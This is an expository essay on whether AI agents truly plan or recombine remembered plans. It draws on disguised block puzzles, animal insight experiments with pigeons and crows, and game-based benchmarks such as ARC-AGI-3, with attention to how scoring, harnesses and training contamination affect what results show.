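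Bohnet and colleagues tried to make the structure itself harder to recognize by turning block problems into problems about a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. The table became a "root", the hand became a "transfer node", and block C sitting on block A became an arrow from A to C. Actions consisted of detaching and attaching points. Unlike random strings, these names describe what the actions do, so the change removes the familiar setting but keeps some of the meaning.

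In one series, the model had to build a single tower out of a growing number of blocks taken from other towers. Gemini 3 Pro solved problems with more than 100 such blocks in the ordinary version. In the graph version, it failed occasionally from about 90 blocks and consistently above 150. Bohnet and colleagues think the graph version was probably harder because the model had not seen the problem presented that way in training. They take its continued success as a sign of real reasoning about structure.

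A simple procedure would also explain much of this result. In that series, each block the model needed was in a different tower, so clearing the blocks above each one and then building the new tower from the bottom gives the shortest plan. When the researchers put two needed blocks in each tower, the model solved about the same share of problems, 58%, but its valid plans were 25–35% longer than necessary. An agent would behave this way if it kept to one procedure when the situation called for another. Bohnet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the model was repeatedly applying a pattern.

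Combining renaming with a changed rule would be a better test of this kind of retrieval. Gemini 3.1 Pro's procedure of first putting every block on the table needs room for all of them. A researcher could rename everything with random strings and add a rule that the table has room for only two stacks. Suppose C is on A, B stands beside them, and the goal is B on C and C on A. The correct plan is to stack B on C. A model that recognized Blocksworld and began by unstacking everything would fail because A and B would leave no room on the table for C. The same procedure would succeed with unlimited space, so the two versions form a minimal pair, and neither contains familiar words that could help the model.

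## Can known actions be combined into new plans?

A researcher can rename a problem to disguise a plan the agent may have stored, or ask for a plan the agent has probably never met. Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, point out that an animal with ten behaviors can perform 1,000 sequences of three behaviors and 10 billion sequences of ten. No animal has time to try more than a tiny fraction of the ten-behavior sequences. If an agent produces a correct plan that is new to it, a natural explanation is that it knows what each action does and worked out how to combine them.

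But the agent may have stored several short plans and run them one after another. In that case the sequence is new, but every part of it comes from memory.

### Ways in which a plan can be new

- New instance. The objects or the starting arrangement differ, but a stored template still fits, as when the tower consists of X, Y and Z.
- Longer plan. The tower has 30 blocks instead of three. An agent that knows the general procedure only has to keep repeating it, which also helps with the competition problems that have hundreds of blocks.
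- New interaction between subgoals. The agent can achieve each part of the goal, but achieving one part interferes with another in a way that it hasn't met before.

Performance depends heavily on what is new about a problem. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) describes a program that learned to predict the state that follows an action. The correct state was among its top five guesses 99.7% of the time on problems from its training, 54.6% on new problems in a familiar domain, and 6.6% in new domains, where guessing would have given about 4%. Part of the drop from 99.7% to 54.6% occurred because the test on new problems had harder wrong options.

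Longer problems often differ from shorter ones in more than length. In *Planning with Transformers* (2026), a model trained only on small block problems failed on larger ones, partly because it had never seen the symbols for the extra blocks, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to plan. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) avoids a similar problem with maps by placing small training maps at random positions inside larger ones, which allows longer distances to be tested without changing the size of the map.

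### Measuring novelty

One measure of how unfamiliar a plan is would be its distance from the nearest stored plan. A researcher replaces the objects' names with slots and counts the moves that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the stored plan into the new one. In an earlier example, C could go to the table only from on top of B, so the correct plan was C onto B, C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. That is one insertion away from the usual plan, yet someone who knows only the usual plan has to work out why the extra move helps. The plan for a 30-block tower is dozens of moves away from any three-block plan, but the general procedure produces it easily. Distance therefore doesn't measure how hard a plan is to produce from memory.

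If a model's developer has published its training text, researchers can search it for the plan. The search will probably miss the same plan in different words, and even if the plan isn't there, its parts may be. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, looked for the parts of solutions instead. They trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, further on multiplication and other problems, and counted how often the partial computations needed for a new problem had appeared in that training. These counts partly explained which new problems the model solved.

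A retrieval baseline measures more directly how well an agent could do from memory alone. The simplest version finds the most similar stored problem and substitutes the new names into its plan. A fair baseline should also be able to join fragments of stored plans, since a real agent might do so.

### Pigeons and a banana

In 1917, Wolfgang Köhler reported a famous case of animals combining actions. He put a banana out of reach in the corner of a room and left a crate about 2.5 meters away. Six chimpanzees jumped for the banana but couldn't reach it. One of them paced for several minutes, then suddenly moved the crate close to the banana, jumped from it and tore the banana down. Köhler took such sudden, smooth solutions as signs of insight rather than trial and error. But the chimpanzee may already have learned, on separate occasions, to push things and to climb on them.

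In *'Insight' in the pigeon* (1984), Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues controlled what their pigeons had learned. They trained the birds to push a small box toward a green spot that they kept moving around the edge of the chamber. Separately, they taught them to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana above it. They never rewarded pushing when the banana was present, and they left each bird with an out-of-reach banana until it stopped flying or jumping at it. For the test, they hung the banana out of reach, put the box elsewhere and removed the green spot.

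The first three birds behaved almost identically. Each bird looked back and forth between the banana and the box, then rather suddenly began pushing the box toward the banana. The bird corrected its course on the way, stopped in the right place, climbed onto the box and pecked the banana.

Two other birds had learned to climb and peck but not to push, and they never pushed the box. Their failure fits both explanations, because an agent can't infer what pushing would achieve if it has never learned that pushing moves a box. Two more birds had learned to push, but not toward a target. They pushed the box all over the chamber, and one took more than 14 minutes to stop in the right place and climb up. These birds are better evidence against inference, since they had learned what pushing and climbing do and still did not push the box toward the banana. But they had never practiced pushing in a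 straight line, so poor steering may have contributed.

Epstein and colleagues explain the last steps of the successful performance by "automatic chaining". When the bird pushes the box, it ends up seeing a box under a banana, which is its cue to climb and peck. They were less sure why the birds pushed toward the banana. Birds that had learned to push toward the spot but not to peck the banana pushed toward the banana only after they had also learned to peck it. The birds may have come to treat both the spot and the banana as things worth approaching.

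Epstein (1987), in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, taught one bird a fourth skill, opening a door. When he put the box behind the door and the banana out of reach, the bird quickly combined all four skills. The pigeons' sequences were new by any of the measures above, but joining separately trained parts explains most of what they did.

### How an animal can learn a chain

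Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, uses a model in which an animal learns a chain of actions backwards from the reward. Suppose that taking action *B* in situation *S* leads to situation *S′*. The animal updates two stored values:

- *v*(*S*, *B*) rises by *α* × (*u*(*S′*) + *w*(*S′*) − *v*(*S*, *B*))
- *w*(*S*) rises by *α* × (*u*(*S′*) + *w*(*S′*) − *w*(*S*))

Here *v* is the value of taking the action in that situation, *w* is the learned value of being in a situation, and *u* is the situation's inborn value, which is high for food. The learning rate *α* sets how much each value changes. Because *w*(*S′*) appears in both rules, an action can gain value by leading to a situation that has become valuable.

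In one experiment that Lind simulated, apes learned to take a tube and use it on an apparatus to get food. Suppose food is worth 1, *α* is 0.5, and everything else starts at zero.

| After trial | Value of taking the tube | Value of using it | Learned value of the apparatus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Taking the tube never brings food directly, but it gains value from the second trial on. Suppose the ape now has to choose between the tube and three useless objects, an hour before it can use its choice. Under the choice rule from the two-step task, with *T* = 5, the ape takes the tube about 80% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It appears to be planning for the next hour, but it is only choosing the object with the highest stored value.

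Lind's simulations reproduced the main patterns in two published experiments, one with apes and one with ravens. He concludes that researchers can't rule out associative learning as the whole explanation of either set of results.

Chaining has a weakness too, because the animal must first come across the sequence. Lind and Jon-And cite observations that wild chimpanzees took nearly four years to learn to combine the five actions needed to crack a nut with stones. An animal can learn a sequence faster if someone has trained the parts, as with the pigeons, or if inborn tendencies reduce the number of sequences it tries. A long sequence that appears quickly without either kind of help would therefore be evidence against chaining.

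### Crows that join and fetch tools

New Caledonian crows use sticks as tools in the wild. In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (2018), von Bayern, Danel and colleagues gave eight of them a box with food inside. The crows first pushed the food out with long sticks. The researchers then gave them only pieces that were too short, some of them hollow so that another piece could fit inside.

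Four crows joined two pieces and got the food after handling the pieces for about four to six minutes. The other four kept reaching with the short pieces. Köhler's chimpanzee Sultan, who joined two bamboo canes to reach bananas, had needed more than an hour and a hint from an experimenter, who poked a finger into the hollow end of one cane.

Crows naturally poke sticks into holes, so a crow might join two pieces by accident and then learn from the reward. Von Bayern and colleagues think this is unlikely. The crows concentrated on the box where they could see the food, and they fitted the pieces together with one or a few slow, forceful movements, unlike the rapid probing they use to search holes. They then took the new tool to the box.

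In a later test, the food was sometimes close enough to reach with a single piece. The crows tried a joined tool first on 79% of trials when the food was far and on 29% when it was close, although the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four birds. By then they had earned food with joined tools many times and had practiced with short and long sticks at both distances, so they could have learned to use the food's position as a cue.

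One crow, Mango, also made tools of three and four pieces when two were too short. He tried to add a third piece on the first trial, before anyone had rewarded him for doing so. This is good evidence that he was responding to the length he needed. But the rule "add a piece if the tool is too short" is enough to produce this behavior, so it is an example of a longer plan and not of a new interaction.

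In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (2019), Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues designed their experiments to exclude chaining. In one version, a crow had to use a short stick to get a stone out of a tube, then drop the stone onto a platform to release meat. Another stick, useless for this task, lay in a third place. Screens prevented the crow from seeing more than one place at a time, so it couldn't simply respond at each step to what was in view, as the pigeons may have done.

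Of 11 crows that started with this version, four chose correctly on at least 16 of their first 20 trials. A crow choosing at random between the two tools would do this well about 0.6% of the time. In a second experiment, the researchers mixed in trials in which the crow already had the right stone and only had to take it to the platform. Four of eight crows eventually passed, one of them after 69 trials. The crows did worse throughout when they had to start with a stone instead of a stick.

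Gruber and colleagues call these results conclusive evidence of planning several steps ahead. An explanation based on learning would require the crows to remember what they had just seen. Lind and Jon-And describe evidence that animals retain a fading memory trace of this kind for seconds or minutes. The trace of a baited platform could then be the cue for fetching a stone, and the trace of a baited tube the cue for fetching a stick. The crows had many rewarded trials to learn this, and they averaged 30.7 errors in the second stage of training alone.

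In a third experiment, both places contained the same kind of tool, and the crow had to choose the place it could open. Three crows scored 16, 17 and 18 out of 20 on the version that started with a stick. But a crow that had learned to take sticks to tubes and stones to platforms would pass this version too. Lind's simulations did not include the crow experiments, so we don't know whether his model would learn as fast as the best crows. *The irreconcilability of insight*, a philosophical review, argues that some cases of animal insight resist an associative explanation.

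### Where joined fragments fail

A simple retrieval baseline for block problems shows which plans an agent can make by joining fragments. Suppose the baseline has one stored routine for putting any block *x* on any block *y*. If *x* is already on *y*, the routine does nothing. Otherwise, it moves whatever is on top of either block to the table and puts *x* on *y*. To build a tower with A on B and B on C, the baseline runs the routine once for each half of the goal.

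If a system that splices plan fragments builds a tower of A on B on C by putting B on C first and then A on B, it succeeds from 11 of the 13 possible starting arrangements, including the finished tower itself. In the opposite order it succeeds from only two, because it has to take A off to move B. One fragment undoing the work of another is the simplest interaction that splicing gets wrong. When one order works, the system can find it by trying both.

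Neither order works from the other two arrangements, in which A is on the table with C on top of it. One of them is the original three-block puzzle, where B has to be moved between the two moves that get A onto B. An agent that runs each fragment whole can't produce that sequence.

Fragments also fail when they need the same limited resource. Suppose an agent has a separate plan for delivering each of two packages to London, but its truck has fuel for only one trip. Either plan works alone, but if the agent runs one after the other, the second delivery fails. An agent that reasons from what each action uses up would load both packages before leaving. With enough fuel, running both plans would work, but the truck would make the trip twice, so a needlessly long plan can also be a sign of splicing.

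These results limit what we can conclude when an agent produces a plan it has never seen. The program that tries both orders solves about 85% of the 13 arrangements. If an agent that infers solves 90%, a correct answer from a random start raises the probability of inference from 50% to only 52%. A correct answer from one of the two hard starts would be much stronger evidence if the puzzle were not so well known. Even with an unfamiliar puzzle, an agent might have a procedure that avoids the interaction, such as putting every block on the table first. The test therefore needs an interaction between subgoals that is new to the agent and that its existing procedures don't already handle.

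### Language models on longer problems

In 2023, Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. After training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones, even when it was trained on written-out steps. The researchers concluded that the models matched pieces of computations they had seen without learning a general method.

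Later experiments suggest that the outcome depends on what the training teaches. In *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data* (2024), Kim, Lee and colleagues trained a model to find the only path through grids of up to 10×10 squares and tested it on grids of up to 20×20. After training on the correct paths alone, it solved 19% of the test grids. When the examples also traced the path step by step, it solved at most 26.5%. It did best, solving 76.5%, when the examples listed the squares reachable from each square, including dead ends, until the search had connected the start to the goal.

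The model had learned a search procedure from examples, but the procedure depends on where each move leads in the particular grid, so it is closer to means-end inference than to recall of a path. Similarly, *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports that once models had discovered a strategy, they could apply it to deeper problems than those in training. Discovering deeper strategies remained hard, and larger models did only slightly better.

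Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested models on the 8-puzzle, which involves sliding eight numbered tiles around a 3×3 board until they are in order. They generated 50 of the 181,440 solvable arrangements at random. Without tools such as code, GPT-5-Thinking solved at most 30% of them with one attempt at each, and 68% when given up to three more attempts, a description of its errors and the length of the shortest solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one puzzle with one attempt at each.

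In another condition, the researchers listed the legal moves and asked for one move at a time, and no model solved any puzzle. They took this as evidence of weak planning, since the models no longer had to work out which moves were legal. But each request contained only the board, the legal moves and the previous move, so the model had no record of its earlier plan. It could make a sensible plan on each turn and still undo its earlier moves. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position on every puzzle.

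Newer models do much better on sliding puzzles. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, used 4×4 boards, some with fixed obstacles, and asked models for the whole solution in one response without tools. Each puzzle's shortest solution took 10 to 40 moves in the main set and 50 or 60 in a harder one.

| Model | Solved, main set | Shortest solution, main set | Solved, harder set | Average extra moves when solved, harder set |
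|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 100% | 71 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 100% | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 100% | 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 64.2% | 182 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 11.7% | 145 |

The models are very unlikely to have stored solutions to random boards of this size, but a general method would explain much of their success. People often solve sliding puzzles one row at a time, with practiced maneuvers for the last tile in a row. This method works on any ordinary board but wastes many moves, as the models did on the harder set. It doesn't easily explain how Astra found a shortest solution for more than a quarter of the boards in the main set, which suggests that Astra was also comparing alternatives.

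Cheng and Ling also chose boards with a shortest solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its place. A player therefore never has to undo progress on these boards, as one must in the three-block puzzle after putting B on C. The models undid progress anyway. Every move takes one tile either a step closer to its place or a step farther away, so a solution with 71 extra moves includes about 35 in the wrong direction. Astra recovered from all of them, but the experiment can't show whether it would recognize in advance that a board required such a move.

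## Does planning carry over to environments with unfamiliar rules?

An agent that solves a new problem under known rules may be joining stored plans or following a stored procedure. Researchers can make both harder by giving the agent novel dynamics, meaning rules it has never met. Most of the rules are new, which goes further than changing one rule of a familiar puzzle, and the agent has to find out what its actions do before it can plan with them. Often nobody tells it the rules or even the goal.

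### How a program makes new environments

People can design such environments by hand, but researchers often use procedural generation, in which a program makes them by random choice. Suppose a program makes games in which a player moves around a grid, has to get through a locked door, and comes across four colored objects on the way. The program starts from a number called a seed, which determines all its random choices, and then picks:

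- a layout, meaning the positions of the walls, the door, the objects and the player
- parameters, such as the size of the grid and the number of moves allowed
- rules, here what each object does when the player touches it: unlock the door, lock it again, send the player back to the start, remove the nearest wall, or nothing.

The same seed always produces the same game, so a researcher can give several agents identical games and hold others back for testing. Each of the four objects has one of five possible effects, so there are 5⁴ = 625 sets of rules. In 4⁴ = 256 of them no object unlocks the door, so the program has to discard those, leaving 369.

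How much a new game tests depends on which of these choices is new to the agent.

| What is new | Example | What happens to a stored procedure, "touch blue, then go to the door" |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | The walls and objects are in other places | It still works |
| Parameter | The player has 12 moves instead of 20 | It works unless the route is too long |
| Rule | Touching blue sends the player back to the start | It fails |

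### From Procgen to novel games

Early tests of this kind mostly varied layouts. Procgen, which Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, is a set of 16 simple video games with generated levels. An agent trains on some levels and then plays others. A good score on the new levels shows that the agent did not memorize the training levels. But each game's rules and objective stay the same, so a habit that suits every level is enough to score well.

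XLand, a generated 3D world from DeepMind, also varied goals and rules. In the version Bauer and colleagues used in 2023, the agent had to infer some of the rules by acting. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, regard this as progress but think the games in such tests are often too simple for today's language models.

One proposal is to test AI systems on "novel games", in which the rules, the properties of objects or the goal are unknown at first or change during play. The games should be easy for ordinary people to learn, and varied enough to require different kinds of knowledge, for example about physical objects in one game and other players in the next. A game stops being novel once people and models have played it, so the proposal calls for a process that keeps producing new ones.

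Ying and colleagues describe learning a game as a calculation of probabilities:

P(rules | observations) ∝ P(observations | rules) × P(rules | general knowledge).

Suppose the player touches the blue object on the fifth move and the door unlocks. Either touching blue unlocks the door, or the door unlocks by itself after five moves. Both rules fit what happened equally well, so only general knowledge of games favors the first. If the player restarts and makes five moves without touching blue, the result will show which rule is right. A player who makes those moves to find out how the door works is doing a kind of means-end inference, even though the moves bring the player no closer to the door.

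Ying and colleagues therefore propose measuring how quickly an agent learns and how it explores, as well as its final score. In earlier experiments by Tsividis and colleagues, people mostly tried actions that would reveal how a game worked, while a standard reinforcement-learning program wandered over much of the screen. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that a system with wide enough training might adapt well without building any model of its environment. Their proposal contains no results.

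### AI GameStore

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) put part of the idea into practice in *AI GAMESTORE*. They chose 100 games suited to short sessions from thousands of popular phone and computer games. A language model wrote a simplified version of each, and a person played it and requested corrections until it worked, which took about 30 minutes per game. Three people then rated what each game demands of a player. One scale, world-model learning, covers how much the player has to discover.

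| Level | What the player has to discover | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the rules are stated or obvious | Tic-tac-toe |
| 1 | Very little in a familiar setting | A maze with colored exits |
| 2 | A few new mechanics that are easy to find | One type of button unlocks certain doors |
| 3 | Hidden mechanics, with few possibilities to try | A door that opens in an unusual way |
| 4 | An unfamiliar system that takes deliberate exploration | Crafting recipes without a manual |
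| 5 | A very unfamiliar system that takes planned experiments | *Outer Wilds*, where the player works out physical laws |

The 100 games average only 0.52 on this scale, so most require almost no discovery. They are also close copies of games that a model may know. People who compared clips rated the similarity between a copy's mechanics and the original's at 86 out of 100, versus 17 for unrelated games.

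In the main experiment, 106 people played ten games each, for two minutes per game. Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, played every game in the set, and the game paused every second to let the model choose its moves. The best models' geometric mean score was about 8% of the median human score. A few very low scores pull a geometric mean down sharply. A model that scored 20% on 65 games and 1%, the lowest score allowed, on the other 35 would average 7%. The real results had roughly this pattern.

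The models did worst on games that demand a lot of memory, planning or world-model learning. Few games were rated as demanding much world-model learning, and a game that demands one ability often demands others, so the result doesn't show which ability the models lacked. The models date from 2025 and have since been superseded.

### Hero's Journey

Exploring and inferring rules are separate skills, and Hero's Journey, a set of text adventures by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), tests only the second. The agent reads accounts of earlier warriors who bought a weapon, traveled to a castle and defeated its guardian. The right weapon depends on the guardian's class and role, but the agent isn't told the rule. In one task, the class and role each add to the required weapon size. A ranger adds 2 and a berserker adds 1, so a guardian who is both requires a size 3 weapon. The accounts contain enough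 information to work out the rule, but they don't include the combination the agent faces.

An attempt takes four actions: go to the armory, buy a weapon, go to the guardian, fight. There are five possible sizes, so trying them all takes at most 20 actions, and that is the agent's whole budget. An agent that never works out the rule can therefore still succeed, but it loses points for the extra attempts. If there are *n* possible answers and the agent succeeds on attempt *t*,

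efficiency = (*n*/*t* − 1) / (*n* − 1).

With five sizes, efficiency is 1 for success on the first attempt, 0.38 on the second, 0.17 on the third, 0.06 on the fourth and 0 on the fifth. The final score is the average efficiency times the success rate. An agent that tried the sizes in random order would average 0.32, so a score well above zero does not show that the agent inferred the rule.

The hidden rule concerns the weapon in half of the eight tasks and extra steps in the other half, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon. The table shows the scores of the two strongest models and of seven people, along with the average score for trying the possible answers in random order.

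| Hidden rule | Possible answers | Random order | People | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon: the two traits add up | 5 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Weapon: one trait sets size, the other color | 9 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Weapon: one trait decides what the other controls | 6 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Weapon: one role overrides the usual rule | 4 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
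| Steps: the two traits add up | 3 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Steps: one trait sets the step, the other its position | 4 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Steps: one trait decides what the other controls | 3 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Steps: one role overrides the usual rule | 4 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

The second row is the best evidence of inference because none of the accounts shows the right weapon. A model can't copy it and has to combine the size that goes with the guardian's class with the color that goes with its role. Both models did this better than the people.

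On the extra steps, GPT-5.4-mini scored below random order every time and GPT-OSS-120B did so twice. Random order may do slightly worse on these tasks than the table shows, because a wrong procedure can use more actions than the right one, but that can't explain a score of 0.03. The limit of 512 tokens per response may have lowered the models' scores. The human comparison group was also small, with seven people each playing one version of each task.

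Some of the success on the weapon tasks came from copying. In the third row, the models did best when they had read only some of the accounts. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the number of weapons the accounts mention. If an agent has seen only three weapons, including the right one, picking one at random succeeds a third of the time. More accounts make the rule easier to infer but also add wrong weapons to copy, and the scores followed the chance of copying the right one.

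### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known test in unfamiliar environments. Human designers, rather than a generator, made its games (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64×64 colored cells and can use up to five keys, click a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to teach the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

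The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so that a player needs only basic ideas such as objects, inside and outside, gravity, and agents with goals. They also compared new games with old ones, and considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate programs. For two programs of 200 lines each, that means a joint program of 200 lines or fewer.

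Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it only if at least two of them finished it. "Humans can solve 100% of the environments" therefore means that some people solved each game, and a typical person may still fail some of them. For each level, the baseline is the number of actions taken by the middle player among those who completed it, or by the slower of the two middle players. An agent that completes a level with *a* actions against a baseline of *h* scores

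(*h* / *a*)²,

with a cap of 1.15. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, and a game's total can't exceed the share for the levels completed.

| Agent's performance in a game of five levels | Score |
|---|---|
| Completes every level with the baseline number of actions | 100% |
| Completes three levels at the baseline and then gets stuck | 40% |
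| Completes every level with twice the baseline number of actions | 25% |
| Completes every level with five times the baseline number of actions | 4% |

The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline on a level. In March 2026 the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the 55 games reserved for testing commercial models. If every game had five levels, an agent would get about the same score by matching people on the first level of four games and completing nothing else.

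In 2025, a preview with six games ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), an agent could take up to 96,000 actions in a private game. With that many actions, an agent can make a lot of progress by trial and error, so completing a level is weaker evidence of planning. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best entry, a reinforcement-learning system, reached 12.58% action efficiency. The games and the scoring later changed, so this figure isn't comparable with 2026 scores.

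### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (3 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. The model scored 99.9% (also reported by EconoTimes, 2026) with a "Provider Adapter", which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers.

The gap is probably due to memory. On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting preserved the model's reasoning between moves, and the other condensed the record when it grew long. With both settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the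 first.

An agent that forgets why it made a move may have to use extra actions to repeat an experiment. The squaring then magnifies the effect of even a small amount of waste on the score. Astra would score 62.7% if it completed every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, though it could also get this score by failing some late levels.

The Standard score is fairer for comparing models from different companies, since all of them get the same harness. The higher score is more relevant to whether Astra can discover rules and plan with them, because people also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. As far as the published description shows, the model reached 99.9% without being told how the games work. Some other harnesses contain strategies from people who have seen the games, and the gains from those strategies often don't transfer. In the foundation's early tests,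 one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

More near-perfect scores have appeared since, but they are harder to interpret. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) lists several between 95% and 100%, including about 99.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These scores are self-reported and come from the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. The foundation has published a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves. This is pure retrieval, so a perfect public score doesn't require any planning.

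The foundation's competition tests systems on hidden games, and they must run without internet access on a single graphics processor for at most nine hours. Banwait reports a score of 16.53 on these games for his own system, which uses a small open model. The winner of the competition's first milestone had scored 1.21. Success in unfamiliar games therefore still depends heavily on model size and computing power.

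### Finding the rules or finding the plan

An agent that fails in an unfamiliar game may have misread the screen, explored badly, inferred the wrong rules, or planned badly from the right ones. Only bad planning is a failure of means-end inference in the ordinary sense, where the agent already has a model of what its actions do. A researcher can separate planning from discovery by testing the agent on two equally difficult games, with the rules hidden in one and stated in the other.

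| Rules hidden | Rules stated | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | The agent can plan but didn't find the rules |
| Fails | Fails | The agent can't plan in this game, or can't read the screen |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The agent can find the rules and plan with them |
| Succeeds | Fails | The agent succeeded by trial and error, or learns better from acting than from a description |

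Banwait tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on one difficult level of an ARC-AGI-3 game, with and without a briefing that explained the objects and mechanics. With screenshots alone, the model used all its actions on objects that did nothing. With the briefing, it completed the level in six actions. This is a single level, and the briefing may have given away part of the solution, but the result suggests that the model could plan once it knew the rules.

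He concludes that the main obstacle is perception, but the briefing also told the model the rules, so that test can't distinguish bad perception from bad rule discovery. A separate test on an easier level isolates perception better. The model failed after 200 to 300 actions when it received the grid as a list of numbers, and succeeded in 12 to 24 when it received an image. That test was a single trial. The foundation disagrees that perception is the limit, because models with a hand-written strategy can solve games in the original format. But the two findings are compatible, because a strategy that tells a model what to look for may make up for poor perception.

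Zheng and colleagues compared models' game scores with their accuracy when asked to state the right weapon or procedure directly. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy was 0.10 higher than its game score on weapons and 0.27 higher on extra steps. Because the game score gives partial credit for later attempts, an agent that inferred the answer equally often and acted on it perfectly would have scored at least as high in the game. GPT-5.4-mini therefore lost some of its game score in carrying out the steps. Qwen3.5-27B, however, did better by playing than by answering on the extra steps.

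Language models can also fail to find rules when no planning is involved. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked models to infer the rules of games, such as chess with altered pieces, from the moves. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 identified one unusual chess rule 55–65% of the time, while models that reasoned at length did so less than 25% of the time. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and later reasoning models do far better on ARC-AGI-3.

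Stating the rules in ordinary words can lead a model to retrieve a stored plan. If a briefing calls one object a key and another a lock, a model can recall what players usually do with keys and locks. Arbitrary names, like those in the disguised block problems, would prevent this.

An efficiency score also mixes discovery and planning. Suppose the best route takes 10 actions, and a baseline player follows it after exploring for 5. An agent that explores for 20 actions and then takes the best route uses 30 in total. An agent that explores for 5 and then takes a wasteful 25-action route also uses 30, so it gets the same score, although only its planning was poor. If both agents played another layout under the same rules, the first would no longer need to explore, and the second would probably waste moves again.

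AutumnBench, a set of grid games that Ying and colleagues describe in their 2025 proposal, tests learning the rules separately from planning with them. The agent first explores freely, with no goal or reward. It then has to predict hidden parts of the picture, spot events that break the rules, and plan. In one game, adding a grey block lowers a balloon. If an agent can spot a balloon moving the wrong way but plans badly, the fault is probably in its planning, since it has already found the rule.

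### Learning what a generator tends to produce

A generator can produce millions of different games and still be predictable. In the grid game, an agent trained on many seeds will have learned that every object has one of five effects, so it can identify which of the 369 rule sets it faces by touching each object once. Someone who has never seen the generator has to consider many more possibilities, such as an object that reverses the arrow keys or works only on every third touch.

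The trained agent still has to find a route to the door using the effects it has discovered, so a good score can be evidence of planning. But the score is poor evidence that the agent can cope with unfamiliar rules, because the agent already knows the generator's list of effects. A researcher can test this by adding an effect that isn't on the list. If performance collapses, the agent had learned to handle only the effects on the list.

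The foundation thinks something similar happened with the first two ARC-AGI tests, which were static puzzles on colored grids. A company can have a model write puzzles in the same style, check the solutions automatically and train on the results, perhaps millions of times. As evidence, the foundation cites a passage of reasoning in which Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to the numbers 3 and 6 as green and magenta, although the prompt never mentioned colors or the test's name. This shows that the model's training data included ARC-AGI material, but not how much that material helped.

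ARC-AGI-3 has some protection against this. Its designers deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, and official scores come only from the private games. But companies can still learn the format, the controls and the kinds of ideas the designers like from the public games. The foundation warns that a company could train on invented lookalike games, which would raise its score without improving performance on anything else.

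### Skill and prior experience

Whether an environment is unfamiliar depends on what the agent has already encountered, and outsiders can't inspect the training data of commercial models. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that with enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a particular task. Skill alone is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, which Chollet defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills given its prior knowledge and experience. If two players both finish a game in ten moves, but one has played a thousand similar games and the other none, the beginner's performance is more impressive.

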